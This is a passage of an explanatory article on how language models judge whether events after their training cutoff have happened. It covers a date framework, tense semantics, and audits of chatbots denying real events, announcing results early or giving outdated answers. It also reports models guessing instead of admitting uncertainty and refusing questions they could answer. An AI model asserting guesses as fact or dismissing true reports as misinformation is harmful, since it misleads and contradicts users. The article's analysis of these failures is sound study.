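# How language models should locate themselves in time relative to unresolved events

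## What does a language model need to know about time?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. It learns from a very large body of text that stops at some date, and people then ask it questions for months or years afterwards. Many of those questions are about things that change, such as who holds an office or whether a trial has ended. To answer them, the model has to place itself in time, which means judging whether an event that its training text described as upcoming has since happened.

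### How a model learns, and why it has no clock

Developers build a model in stages. The first is pre-training on a huge collection of text, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes as learning to predict the next word from the words before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so developers do not repeat it every time the news changes. They then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and answer questions usefully, either by training it on smaller, chosen sets of examples or by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

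Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, which stay the same until the developer trains the model again. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this is a problem because many facts have an expiration date, while most language models learn from text collected at one moment.

A model's prompt is the text it receives when someone uses it. The developer, or the operator of a product, often puts a system prompt containing standing instructions before the conversation. Many products also offer web search, in which the surrounding software looks up pages and copies text from them into the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes further fine-tuning and access to outside stores of recent facts as the way developers keep large models up to date without repeating pre-training.

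A language model has no clock. It computes every answer from its weights, which date from training, and its prompt, so the present date can reach it only as text. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the April 2026 instructions for the model Claude Opus 4.7, which contain a slot for the current date and time. But updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the channel through which other companies' software calls the model, and developers who build on the API have to write the date in themselves. Outsiders cannot check every chat in Anthropic's own apps either, because, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a newer page, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which some chats without web search use. Supplying the date helps, but less than one might hope.

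### Three dates on one line

Let C be the model's cutoff, the date its training text ends, and let N be the present date, when someone is using the model. C always comes before N. The time between them is the unseen period, and the training text covers none of the events that happened in it.

The unseen period is rarely short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page, lists the model's training cutoff as January 2026, its release date as 9 June 2026, and its retirement date as no sooner than 9 June 2027. The unseen period was therefore more than four months long at release, and it will exceed sixteen months before the model retires.

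Let R be the date on which an event's outcome becomes fixed. Since C comes before N, R can fall in only three places on the line.

| Order of the dates | State of the event on the present date | What the model can know without help |
|---|---|---|
| R, then C, then N | Settled | Possibly the outcome, if the training text covered it |
| C, then R, then N | Settled, in the unseen period | At most that the event was coming |
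| C, then N, then R | Pending | At most that the event is coming; nobody has the outcome |

An event is settled if its outcome is already fixed at the present date, and pending if the outcome is still open. This does not depend on what the model knows. An election is settled once the voters have chosen, even if the model does not know the result.

The top row includes the word "possibly" because the training text may contain little about events from the last weeks before the cutoff, and the developer's stated cutoff can differ from where the model's knowledge actually ends.

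An event's row depends on the model and can change over time. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the training cutoff as August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. Something settled in October 2025 therefore falls in Sonnet 4.6's unseen period but inside Opus 4.7's training text. Events also move from the bottom row to the middle one as time passes, even if the model stays the same. Only new training with a later cutoff can move them to the top row.

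### One election, three right answers

The United States held midterm elections on 3 November 2026, with every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate at stake. Text from before the vote treats it as upcoming. A typical line, from the Washington Examiner's *Here are the dates to know for the 2026 midterm elections*, is "The general elections will be held on Nov. 3." Suppose a model was trained on a lot of this text, and a user asks which party won the 2026 midterms.

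If the model is Claude Fable 5 and the month is August 2026, the event is pending. The model should answer that nobody has won yet, because the vote takes place on 3 November. It can add what observers expected when its training text ended, as long as it makes clear that these were only expectations.

If the same model is asked the same question on 5 December 2026, the event has already been settled, during the unseen period. *Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026) reported on 4 November that the Democrats had won majorities in both chambers. The model should give that result if it has searched for it, and otherwise say that the election has taken place but the result came too late for it to have learned. A model that names the Democrats because in January they looked likely to win would happen to be correct, but it would be presenting a forecast as a known result.

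The remaining case is a model whose training text runs past the election. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for each of its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so none of them qualifies. One example would be a model with a March 2027 cutoff that is answering questions that summer. It should state plainly that the Democrats won both chambers. Warning the user that the result may be unknown would also be a mistake, though a milder one, because it would withhold a result that should be in the model's training text.

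A single event can have a different R for each question about it. Control of the House was settled within a day of the vote, but a couple of House seats were still awaiting runoffs on 5 December. On that date, "Which party won the House?" was settled, while "How many seats did it win?" was still pending. The model has to find R for the question that the user asked. The Overseas Vote Foundation's *When is the Next Presidential Election?* (2026) gives the date of the next presidential election as 7 November 2028, so that election is pending for every model now in use.

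### Why August and December look the same from inside

Even a very capable model could not tell that the election was over without a date, a search result or some other clue in the prompt.

A language model's weights and prompt determine the probability of each answer it might give. The weights of Claude Fable 5 are the same in August and in December. If a user asks the same question in both months and nothing else in the prompt depends on the date, each answer has the same probability both times, even though the right answer has changed. If the model treats the election as still to come with probability q, it is right with probability q in August and at most 1 − q in December, so its average accuracy across the two cannot exceed one half. A more intelligent model would have the same limit, because neither its weights nor its prompt would indicate the date.

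The bound applies to answers that commit to one case. A model can avoid it by saying that the vote was due on 3 November 2026 and that, if that day has passed, there is a result the model has not seen. This conditional answer is true in both August and December, but the user still has to work out whether the day has passed.

An election is easy for a model that knows the date, because R was public long before the vote. USAFacts' *Midterm election definition* explains that federal law puts Election Day on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November of even-numbered years. A model that knows this rule and the present date can compare R with N and conclude that the vote is over, even though it cannot name the winner.

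Many events have no fixed date. A court may rule in March or September, and a minister may resign on any day or never. A model can use the present date to work out how long such an event has had to happen, but it still needs a search to learn whether it did. Search results can be out of date because old pages stay online. For example, USAFacts writes on the page that explains the rule, "The next midterm election is on Tuesday, November 3, 2026." That sentence is correct only until the day of the vote, and anyone who finds it in December 2026 has to know the current date to recognize that the election has already happened.

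### "Now", "current" and "next"

The USAFacts sentence went out of date on 4 November, although its wording hadn't changed, because "next" counts from the moment of speaking. Philosophers call a word whose reference shifts with the context an indexical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* includes "now", "today" and "present" among the standard examples, and adds "current" as one that most theorists would accept. David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning in such words. The *character* of "today" is the fixed rule that it refers to the day of speaking. Its *content* is the particular day that the rule picks out, which depends on when the word is used.

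The distinction fits language models fairly well. A model can learn the character of "now" from its training text as thoroughly as any human speaker has. It can't learn the content that way, because every article in that text had its own "now", and none of them is the moment at which the user is typing. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and Mikolov, 2024) gives the example "Who is the US President?", where the correct answer depends entirely on when someone asks, although the only word in the question that indicates time is the verb "is".

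Because verbs have tense, the problem also arises in sentences without the word "now". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists count tense as context-sensitive, so that the content of "Fred is hungry" depends on when it is spoken. A model's use of tense can also reveal what it assumes about the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses tense to infer which year a model implicitly takes to be the present.

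### What a tense commits a speaker to

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1947 that a tense relates three times. Speech time is when the sentence is uttered, event time is when the thing described happens, and reference time is the point from which the speaker views the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) sets out the orderings of these times, which apply to the midterms as follows.

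| Form | Order of the times | Example | What the speaker is committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple past | Event and reference together, then speech | "The Democrats won the House." | The outcome was fixed before now |
| Present perfect | Event, then reference and speech together | "The Democrats have won the House." | The outcome was fixed before now and still bears on the present |
| Future | Speech, then event and reference together | "Voters will choose a new House." | The choice lies ahead |
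| Past perfect | Event, then reference, then speech | "By Christmas the Democrats had won the House." | The outcome was fixed before an earlier moment |
| "Would" | Reference, then event, then speech | "Voters would choose a new House that November." | The choice lay ahead at an earlier moment and is now past |

For a model, speech time is N and event time is R. A model that writes "voters will choose" asserts that R comes after N, and one that writes "the Democrats won" asserts that R comes before N. Any plain statement about the election commits the model to one order or the other, even if the model is only repeating what it read. A future-tense sentence that was correct in January 2026 is false if a model repeats it word for word in December.

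Reference time offers a way around this. In "As of January 2026, the vote had not taken place," the speaker is at N but describes the situation at C, and makes no claim about the months in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that both parties to a conversation must know the reference time. "Chapman breathed a sigh of relief" sounds odd without context but natural after "When Nixon was elected". A model that speaks from its cutoff should therefore name the date, or the listener will take the present as the reference time. "Would" commits the speaker to more, because its order in the table is that of an event in the unseen period (C, then R, then N). A model needs to know that the event has happened before it can use "would" in this sense.

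Reichenbach's scheme is an incomplete theory of tense. For example, a single reference time cannot handle "Sam would have worked". English verbs are also less exact than the table suggests. The present tense can describe a scheduled future event, as in "The train departs at five o'clock tomorrow", so a present-tense verb in the training text does not show whether an event was under way or still to come.

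A model also needs to distinguish processes that were under way from those that were completed. "Sam was building a house" does not imply that Sam built one, since the work may have stopped halfway. Many such processes are still under way when a model's training data ends. If workers were building a stadium in January 2026, a model with that cutoff can truthfully say on any later date that they were building it, but it needs to have learned that they finished before it can say that they built it.

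## How do models misjudge whether an event is settled?

A model that misplaces an event in time usually makes one of three mistakes. It may report a result that does not exist yet, deny something that has happened, or describe the world at its training cutoff as though nothing had changed since. The table gives an invented example of each, for a model whose training text ends in January 2026.

| Error | True state of the event | Example |
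|---|---|---|
| False settlement | Pending | August 2026: "The Democrats won the 2026 midterms." |
| False denial | Settled in the unseen period | December 2026: "No, the Democrats did not win the House." |
| Outdated statement | Settled in the unseen period | February 2027: "The Republicans have a majority in the House." |

The same gap in a model's knowledge can cause a false denial or an outdated statement, often depending on how the question is worded. A model asked "Who controls the House?" may give an outdated answer because nothing in the question suggests a change. If the user asks "Why did the Democrats win the House?", the question presupposes the result, so the model has to accept, check or reject it.

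Journalists who audit chatbots use similar categories. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a list of the ways AI assistants get news wrong. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines out-of-date statements as ones that may once have been true but no longer are. It has a separate category for errors of chronology, which covers both failing to recognise that an event has happened and claiming that a future event, such as the 2028 US election, already has.

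### Results announced too early

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists "temporal disorientation" as a type of hallucination and gives the example of a claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. Bob Dylan won that year, and Murakami has never won. Cossio does not name a model that made the claim, so the example is not evidence that a model made this error. Cossio also attributes 12% of hallucination cases to temporal disorientation, but that share includes outdated facts and anachronisms, so it does not measure how often models wrongly treat an event as settled.

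The claim would be a false settlement only if a model had made it before the announcement in October 2016. Today's chatbots have training cutoffs long after the prize was settled, so for them the claim is an ordinary factual error. It is still a useful example because it probably comes from speculation about who would win. Bookmakers and newspapers treated Murakami as a favourite year after year, so a model's training text would often link his name to the prize without reporting a win. A model that learned this link but not that Murakami was only a favourite would produce this claim.

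The documented cases are mostly from sport, where a published schedule makes it easy to show that no result existed yet. In February 2023, according to Fortune (2023), the Associated Press asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot for the most important thing to happen in sports over the previous 24 hours. Bing described a Super Bowl between the Philadelphia Eagles and the Kansas City Chiefs that was still days away. A year later, a user asked Google's Gemini for the betting odds on the next Super Bowl. The technology site Hypertext reported that Gemini got the date wrong by a day and described a 34–28 win for the San Francisco 49ers. Microsoft's Copilot also described the 49ers' quarterback rallying them to victory, but the Chiefs won the actual game.

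Newer products have also reported wins in matches that had not yet been played. In January 2025 Apple's software for summarising phone notifications showed some users an alert that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* traced the alert to a BBC story about Littler's win in the semi-final the night before. Littler won the final that evening, but the alert was false when it appeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google app hiccup jumps the gun before the Eagles-Commanders game* (2025) described a similar error in December 2025, when Google's app published an AI-generated post about an Eagles victory over the Washington Commanders before the game.

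These incidents show that false settlement happens, but not how often. *LLMLagBench* (2025) offers a partial measure of how readily models answer without knowledge. Its questions concern events that nobody could have predicted, and exclude scheduled events and anything general knowledge could answer. For events after a model's knowledge ended, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One model earned full marks on only 20 of 252 such questions, and the paper attributes those to guessing or scoring errors. Wrong answers were not strictly false settlements, because the events had already happened. But the models had never read the outcomes, just as they would not have for pending events.

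### How a preview could become a result

Besides the result, training text about a big event includes many previews, odds, schedules, polls and articles about what each outcome would mean. For an event near the training cutoff, this earlier material may be all there is. Several findings suggest how a model could produce a supposed result from it, though none directly shows a model doing so.

The form of a text can lead a model to treat an unsettled event as settled. A match report needs a winner and a score, so a model that has started writing one has to supply both. *CANDY* (2025), a test of how well models check Chinese news claims, found that many models handling breaking news reproduced the tone and structure of a news report at the expense of accuracy. Bing's account of the Super Bowl looks like another example of this error.

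Models might also treat a forecast as settled because they learn the claim without the words that mark it as uncertain. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents that contained false facts and disclaimers saying the documents were false. The models could easily identify the disclaimers when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but they still mostly absorbed the false facts. The disclaimers clearly weakened belief only when the facts were egregious. If models can absorb a claim despite a disclaimer that it is false, they might also absorb a forecast as fact despite the words "analysts expect". This is an extrapolation, because the documents contained falsehoods rather than forecasts, which often turn out to be right.

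*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common training and testing methods also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a date and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that guesses like this may name a winner even if its training text contains only candidates.

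Training text can't fully explain these mistakes, though. Apple's software had the semi-final story in its prompt and still misread it. Bing named the correct finalists less than two weeks after the teams had qualified, so it had probably found recent previews through web search. Search results can therefore lead a model to treat an unresolved event as settled, though they can also supply the facts that would prevent that mistake.

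### "That didn't happen"

The best-known false denial dates from 3 January 2026. Early that morning, US forces struck Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. President Trump announced the operation on social media hours later (Fortune, 2026).

A little before 9 am Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. The four were the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, plus Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes much of Wired's account.

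ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It said that Maduro was still in power and suggested that the user had confused real tensions with something more dramatic, perhaps because of sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity also answered that there had been no invasion, that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake. He had heard about the test from Wired's executive editor that morning.

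Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid. Marcus similarly told Wired that language models on their own are inevitably stuck in the past.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency in when it searches. Searching costs money and slows the answer, so products automatically route only some questions to search, and companies do not disclose how they do this. Perplexity's spokesperson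 told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which would also be a routing failure. The Tow Center argued that if a company advertises live search, failing to use it on a plain question about current events is a product defect that users shouldn't have to anticipate.

The Tow Center has the better explanation of what went wrong that morning. All four products used models that had finished training before the raid, yet two of them avoided the error, so the training cutoff cannot explain the difference.

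The repeat on 5 January is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was a single answer and two days of news coverage had made the story much easier to find. Within a couple of hours of seeing Wired's query, Marcus found that ChatGPT appeared to be fixed, and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem. The repeat could reflect inconsistent routing, a patch or a search engine that had more pages to return. None of these explanations requires new weights, so they all count against the idea that the cutoff alone explains the problem.

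Neither Wired nor the Tow Center fully explains why ChatGPT denied that the raid had happened. A model with no search and a September 2024 cutoff could have answered that it had no record of a raid but that one might have happened since. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT had no record of the raid, and the failure to search explains why it didn't find one. Saying "That didn't happen" required a further step, from having no record of the raid to asserting that there was none.

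That step may also have affected the decision to search. A system has an obvious reason to search for news if it recognises that the event could fall in the unseen period, but little reason if it treats the question as resting on a false premise. This is inference, since OpenAI does not publish its routing rules, but it would mean that the decision to search depends partly on the model's sense of time.

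The Tow Center was arguably too generous to Perplexity when it called the answer technically accurate because of the phrase "as of late 2025". That date makes the statement about Maduro's presidency true, but it doesn't apply to the separate, undated statement that "there has been no invasion".

### Why a missing record becomes a denial

In a case from the EBU toolkit, the Georgian public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it in the broadcaster's coverage and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not done so. The broadcaster's evaluator pointed out that a lack of coverage does not show whether an event happened. A model that treats its training text as a complete record of the world makes the same mistake about everything that happened after its training cutoff.

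Training text could encourage this in another way. By September 2024 it contained years of reports in which Maduro was president and the US government was hostile to him, but none of his capture. It also contained many fact-checks that debunk startling claims. ChatGPT's answer was structured like one, including an explanation of how the confusion might have started. Developers want models to correct false premises, but a model trained before a surprising event can be unable to distinguish a true report of it from a false premise. This explanation fits the answers' wording, but nobody has tested it on the Maduro question.

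It also fits a case from before the raid. In 2025 two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, returned to Earth after just over nine months on the International Space Station. They had planned to stay eight days, but their spacecraft malfunctioned. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they had not been, and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP got a similar reply on 10 June 2025. As the EBU reported, Gemini called the idea a misconception and stated that no astronauts were "currently stranded in space". That was true in June, since both had landed, but RTP had asked about the past. (In other cases Gemini has taken the present itself for fiction.)

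False denial tells a user who is right that they are wrong, a harm the other two errors mostly don't cause. The Tow Center warned that such answers could persuade people that someone had manipulated them. Models could help by mentioning their cutoffs, but they often don't. In one part of *CANDY*, models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average, and only Yi-large did so consistently, in over 95% of cases.

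Fact-checking tests also show that models are less accurate on claims newer than their training text. *RealFactBench* (2025) tested models on claims from before 2024 and on later ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 70% on the earlier claims to 49% on the later ones. The figures do not separate false denials from other errors, so some of the drop may come from accepting false claims.

If a model stopped denying surprising events by believing whatever users present as news, it would accept more hoaxes. *CANDY* inspected 500 flawed explanations that each model gave of plausible-sounding misinformation, and in over 60% of them the model had gone along with the misinformation. A model therefore needs a way to weigh how surprising a report is against how much time has passed.

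### The world as it stood at the cutoff

Outdated statements attract less attention than false denials, but journalists find them often. For the study behind the toolkit, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a set of 30 questions in late May and early June 2025. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers. The EBU did not count errors about time separately, but it described outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems.

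When asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT also told the German broadcaster DW that Olaf Scholz was chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg was head of NATO. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* noted that Friedrich Merz had replaced Scholz a month earlier and that Mark Rutte had already taken over from Stoltenberg. When RTP asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the results from 2024 instead of those from the election held the month before.

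A model may also describe a past event as still to come because it was pending at the model's cutoff. In May 2025, Gemini and ChatGPT described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility. In June, Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that the NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February" 2025. Anyone who knew it was June could spot the mistake from the date in the answer.

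The likely cause is repetition in the training text. Francis was pope for twelve years, and training text from that period contains an enormous number of present-tense references to "Pope Francis". Even if the training text also covers his successor's first weeks, they are a tiny share of it. This explanation is also an inference, but a safer one than the explanation of false settlement, because it only requires the model to repeat statements that were true when they were written.

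Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions about later events in *LLMLagBench*. It was also the default model in the free Gemini app when the BBC ran its part of the EBU study, yet the app still gave outdated answers. One plausible reason is that the model has no answer to a question about an unfamiliar event, but it does have one to "Who is the Pope?" That answer was correct for years, so nothing prompts the model to decline. The comparison is only suggestive, because the app and the benchmark ran the model under different conditions.

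Search often failed to correct a model's outdated answer. Gemini treated Trump's re-election as hypothetical even though the White House page it cited had the correct information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in the same response that gave the date of his death.

In other cases the search results were old. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that Sweden had not yet joined NATO, and accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said that "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford", copying the present tense of an article published almost twenty years earlier, in 2006.

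Fast-moving stories make this worse because the figures change from one article to the next. Across all the broadcasters, 47% of answers on how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Each question received about 90 answers. The 47% covers every kind of error except sourcing, so it is an upper limit on the share with a significant error about time. But Yle's journalists described assistants combining articles from different dates into a single account, which would produce such errors.

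Later audits suggest that the problem continued into 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and manually assessed repeated answers to 22 of them. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. The charity warned that such mistakes matter when people rely on the answers to learn their rights or entitlements. A separate analysis of fake content and false claims, published that August, found that several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had published articles correcting it (Full Fact, 2026).

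## How well do models know where their own knowledge ends?

A model with the present date and an accurate estimate of where its knowledge ends could avoid many of these mistakes, including ChatGPT's denial of the Venezuela raid. But a model's "cutoff" can mean three dates. The *stated cutoff* is the date the developer publishes. The *effective cutoff* is the date at which the model's knowledge of a subject fades in researchers' tests. The *self-reported cutoff* is the date the model gives when asked where its knowledge ends. These dates are within a month of each other for some models but years apart for others.

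### What developers publish

Even a stated cutoff needs interpretation. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model. The training data cutoff is the date of the latest training text, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these dates are July 2025 and January 2025, so its knowledge of the six months between them is patchier, even though it was trained on text from those months.

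Anthropic's help page for ordinary users gives one date per model, which is sometimes the training data cutoff and sometimes the reliable knowledge cutoff. The page lists August 2025 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this is the training data cutoff for Opus 4.6 and the reliable knowledge cutoff for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives May 2025 as Opus 4.6's reliable knowledge cutoff and January 2026 as Sonnet 4.6's training data cutoff. Sonnet 4.6 may therefore have learned something about an event from October 2025, even though the event falls after its reliable knowledge cutoff.

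In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that Mistral gives no explicit cutoff for its models. They also warn that a stated cutoff may cover only pre-training, while the examples of preferred answers that developers collect later can leak a little information about subsequent events. Such leaks matter for tests of forecasting, which are fair only if the model hasn't already learned the outcome. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing about those events.

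A model's weights cannot contain information from after its release date unless the developer updates them, but its prompt can. Paleka and colleagues report that Anthropic's app apparently gave a model with a November 2024 cutoff a system prompt stating that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

### Old pages in new collections

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's knowledge of a subject can be much older than its newest training text. In the paper's example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff in 2023, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

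Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If pᵢ is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came at position i, the perplexity of a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

If the model gave every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. Models usually assign higher probabilities, and therefore lower perplexity, to text that resembles their training data. So if a page exists in many versions, the one with the lowest perplexity is probably closest to what the model learned.

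Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every article, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results, and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They also tested some models on New York Times articles, using a different set of 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020.

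The method gave sensible results for models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. Their perplexity on Wikipedia was lowest for that month. On newspaper articles, their perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web text ends.

The training data for RedPajama, a newer model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from the middle of 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data, which is public, for the cause and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in it were versions from before 2023.

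Most of the old versions came from Common Crawl, an archive that repeatedly downloads large parts of the web. Developers add its latest crawls to give a model newer information, but a crawl from 2023 also includes pages that have not changed for years, such as other websites' copies of old Wikipedia articles. Deduplication software often misses copies that differ slightly. In one collection, two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty remained because their footnote numbers differed. The software can miss exact copies too, and RedPajama's web text contained the article on the actor Adam Sandler ten times. The 2023 copy of Wikipedia usually contained each article only once, so the older wording appeared more often in the training data.

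The Pythia models provide good evidence that repetition matters. The Pile's builders deliberately included three copies of their March 2020 Wikipedia text, and Pythia's developers trained one set of models on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated version. The models trained on the deduplicated version had an earlier effective cutoff, because removing the extra copies of the 2020 text gave older versions scattered around the web more influence.

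Researchers can check explanations like this only when the training data is public. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Ai2, which develops the open model OLMo, quotes Marc Marone, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the team ran the same analysis on some closed models but could not verify the results.

Perplexity shows which wording a model predicts best, not which answer it would give. A model trained on both the 2019 and the 2023 versions of an article may well answer with the newer facts even if it predicts the older wording better. Perplexity is also a poor guide to when a model's training data ends. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the method's estimates for 13 models with their actual training cutoffs and found an average error of 2.71 years. Estimates based on the models' choice of verb tense were much closer. The perplexity method placed OLMo2-1B at October 2018, although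 its training data ran to December 2023. This comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, because they were looking for the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best, which can be years older than the newest text in its training data.

### Questions about dated events

A more direct way to find the effective cutoff is to ask a model about events from different dates and see after which date its answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* does this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. One question is about the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. Another AI model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with a reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

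The benchmark's developers then order the scores by event date and run an algorithm called PELT to find points where the average score shifts. Adding more of these breaks always makes the averages fit the scores better, so PELT applies a penalty for each break and keeps it only if the improvement exceeds the penalty. The algorithm doesn't require a guess about the cutoff beforehand, and it can find several breaks in one model's scores.

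The table shows some of the results, as they stood in November 2025.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Breaks in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
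| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None published | October 2023 | July 2024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

All three dates agree for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 put its own cutoff eight months before its knowledge of the news collapsed, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was two years too early. (The stated date for Claude Sonnet 4 is itself uncertain, since Anthropic also gave it as March 2025.)

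*LLMLagBench* found at least one break in 34 models. Judged against their last break, 20 of these models reported a cutoff that was too early, at least ten of them by more than a year. Eight reported one that was too late, and the other six were within about a month or answered too vaguely to compare. Models therefore tend to place their cutoff too early, but with many exceptions. All four Llama models tested gave exactly the date published by their developer, Meta, which was later than the measured end of their knowledge.

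Claude Sonnet 4 has two breaks because its knowledge dropped in stages. Its average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It declined to answer 29% of the questions in the earliest period, 47% in the middle one and 95% in the last. *LLMLagBench* suggests that a model like this may have been pre-trained on text up to early 2023 and then trained further on a smaller amount of newer text.

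That may be right, but eleven models from nine companies have this same break, dated either 19 or 26 February 2023. So many developers are unlikely to have ended a stage of training within about a week of each other. The companies may have drawn on the same web archives, or the benchmark's questions may become harder at that point. Grok-4 scored well both before and after the break, so a model that had learned enough about 2023 could still answer the questions. A partial cutoff found this way is good evidence that a model knows less about a period, but weak evidence about how its developer trained it.

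The scoring is also somewhat noisy. In an example from the benchmark's developers, a model is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and answers that he is still alive. The AI evaluator might score this answer highly because it sounds reasonable, even though Foreman died in March 2025.

### When a refusal hides knowledge

Tests like this can place a model's effective cutoff too early if the model refuses to answer. Developers often train a model to decline questions about events after its stated cutoff, and it may then decline even if some of its training text covered the event.

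Paleka and colleagues describe a possible case of a model underestimating how far its knowledge extends. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2023. The two leaders had met on 15 November, just after the model's stated cutoff of October 2023. GPT-4o answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When the researchers added a system prompt giving its knowledge cutoff as November 2023, it answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco.

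Changing one date in the system prompt turned GPT-4o's denial into a confident report of the meeting. If GPT-4o had learned about the meeting in training, its belief about its cutoff had been suppressing a correct answer. Paleka and colleagues couldn't confirm this, because news outlets had already reported in October that a November meeting was likely, and GPT-4o may have guessed the date from those reports. In that case, the new prompt led it to present a planned meeting as one that had taken place, and the answer was correct only because the meeting went ahead. The same kind of reasoning produces false settlement. One example can't distinguish these explanations.

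### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

A test can get around refusals by making the model choose an answer and asking separately whether it knows the answer. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with the FinDendro benchmark in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They wanted to know whether researchers can trust financial backtests, which measure how well a method would have predicted past events. A backtest of a language model means little if the model learned the outcomes in training.

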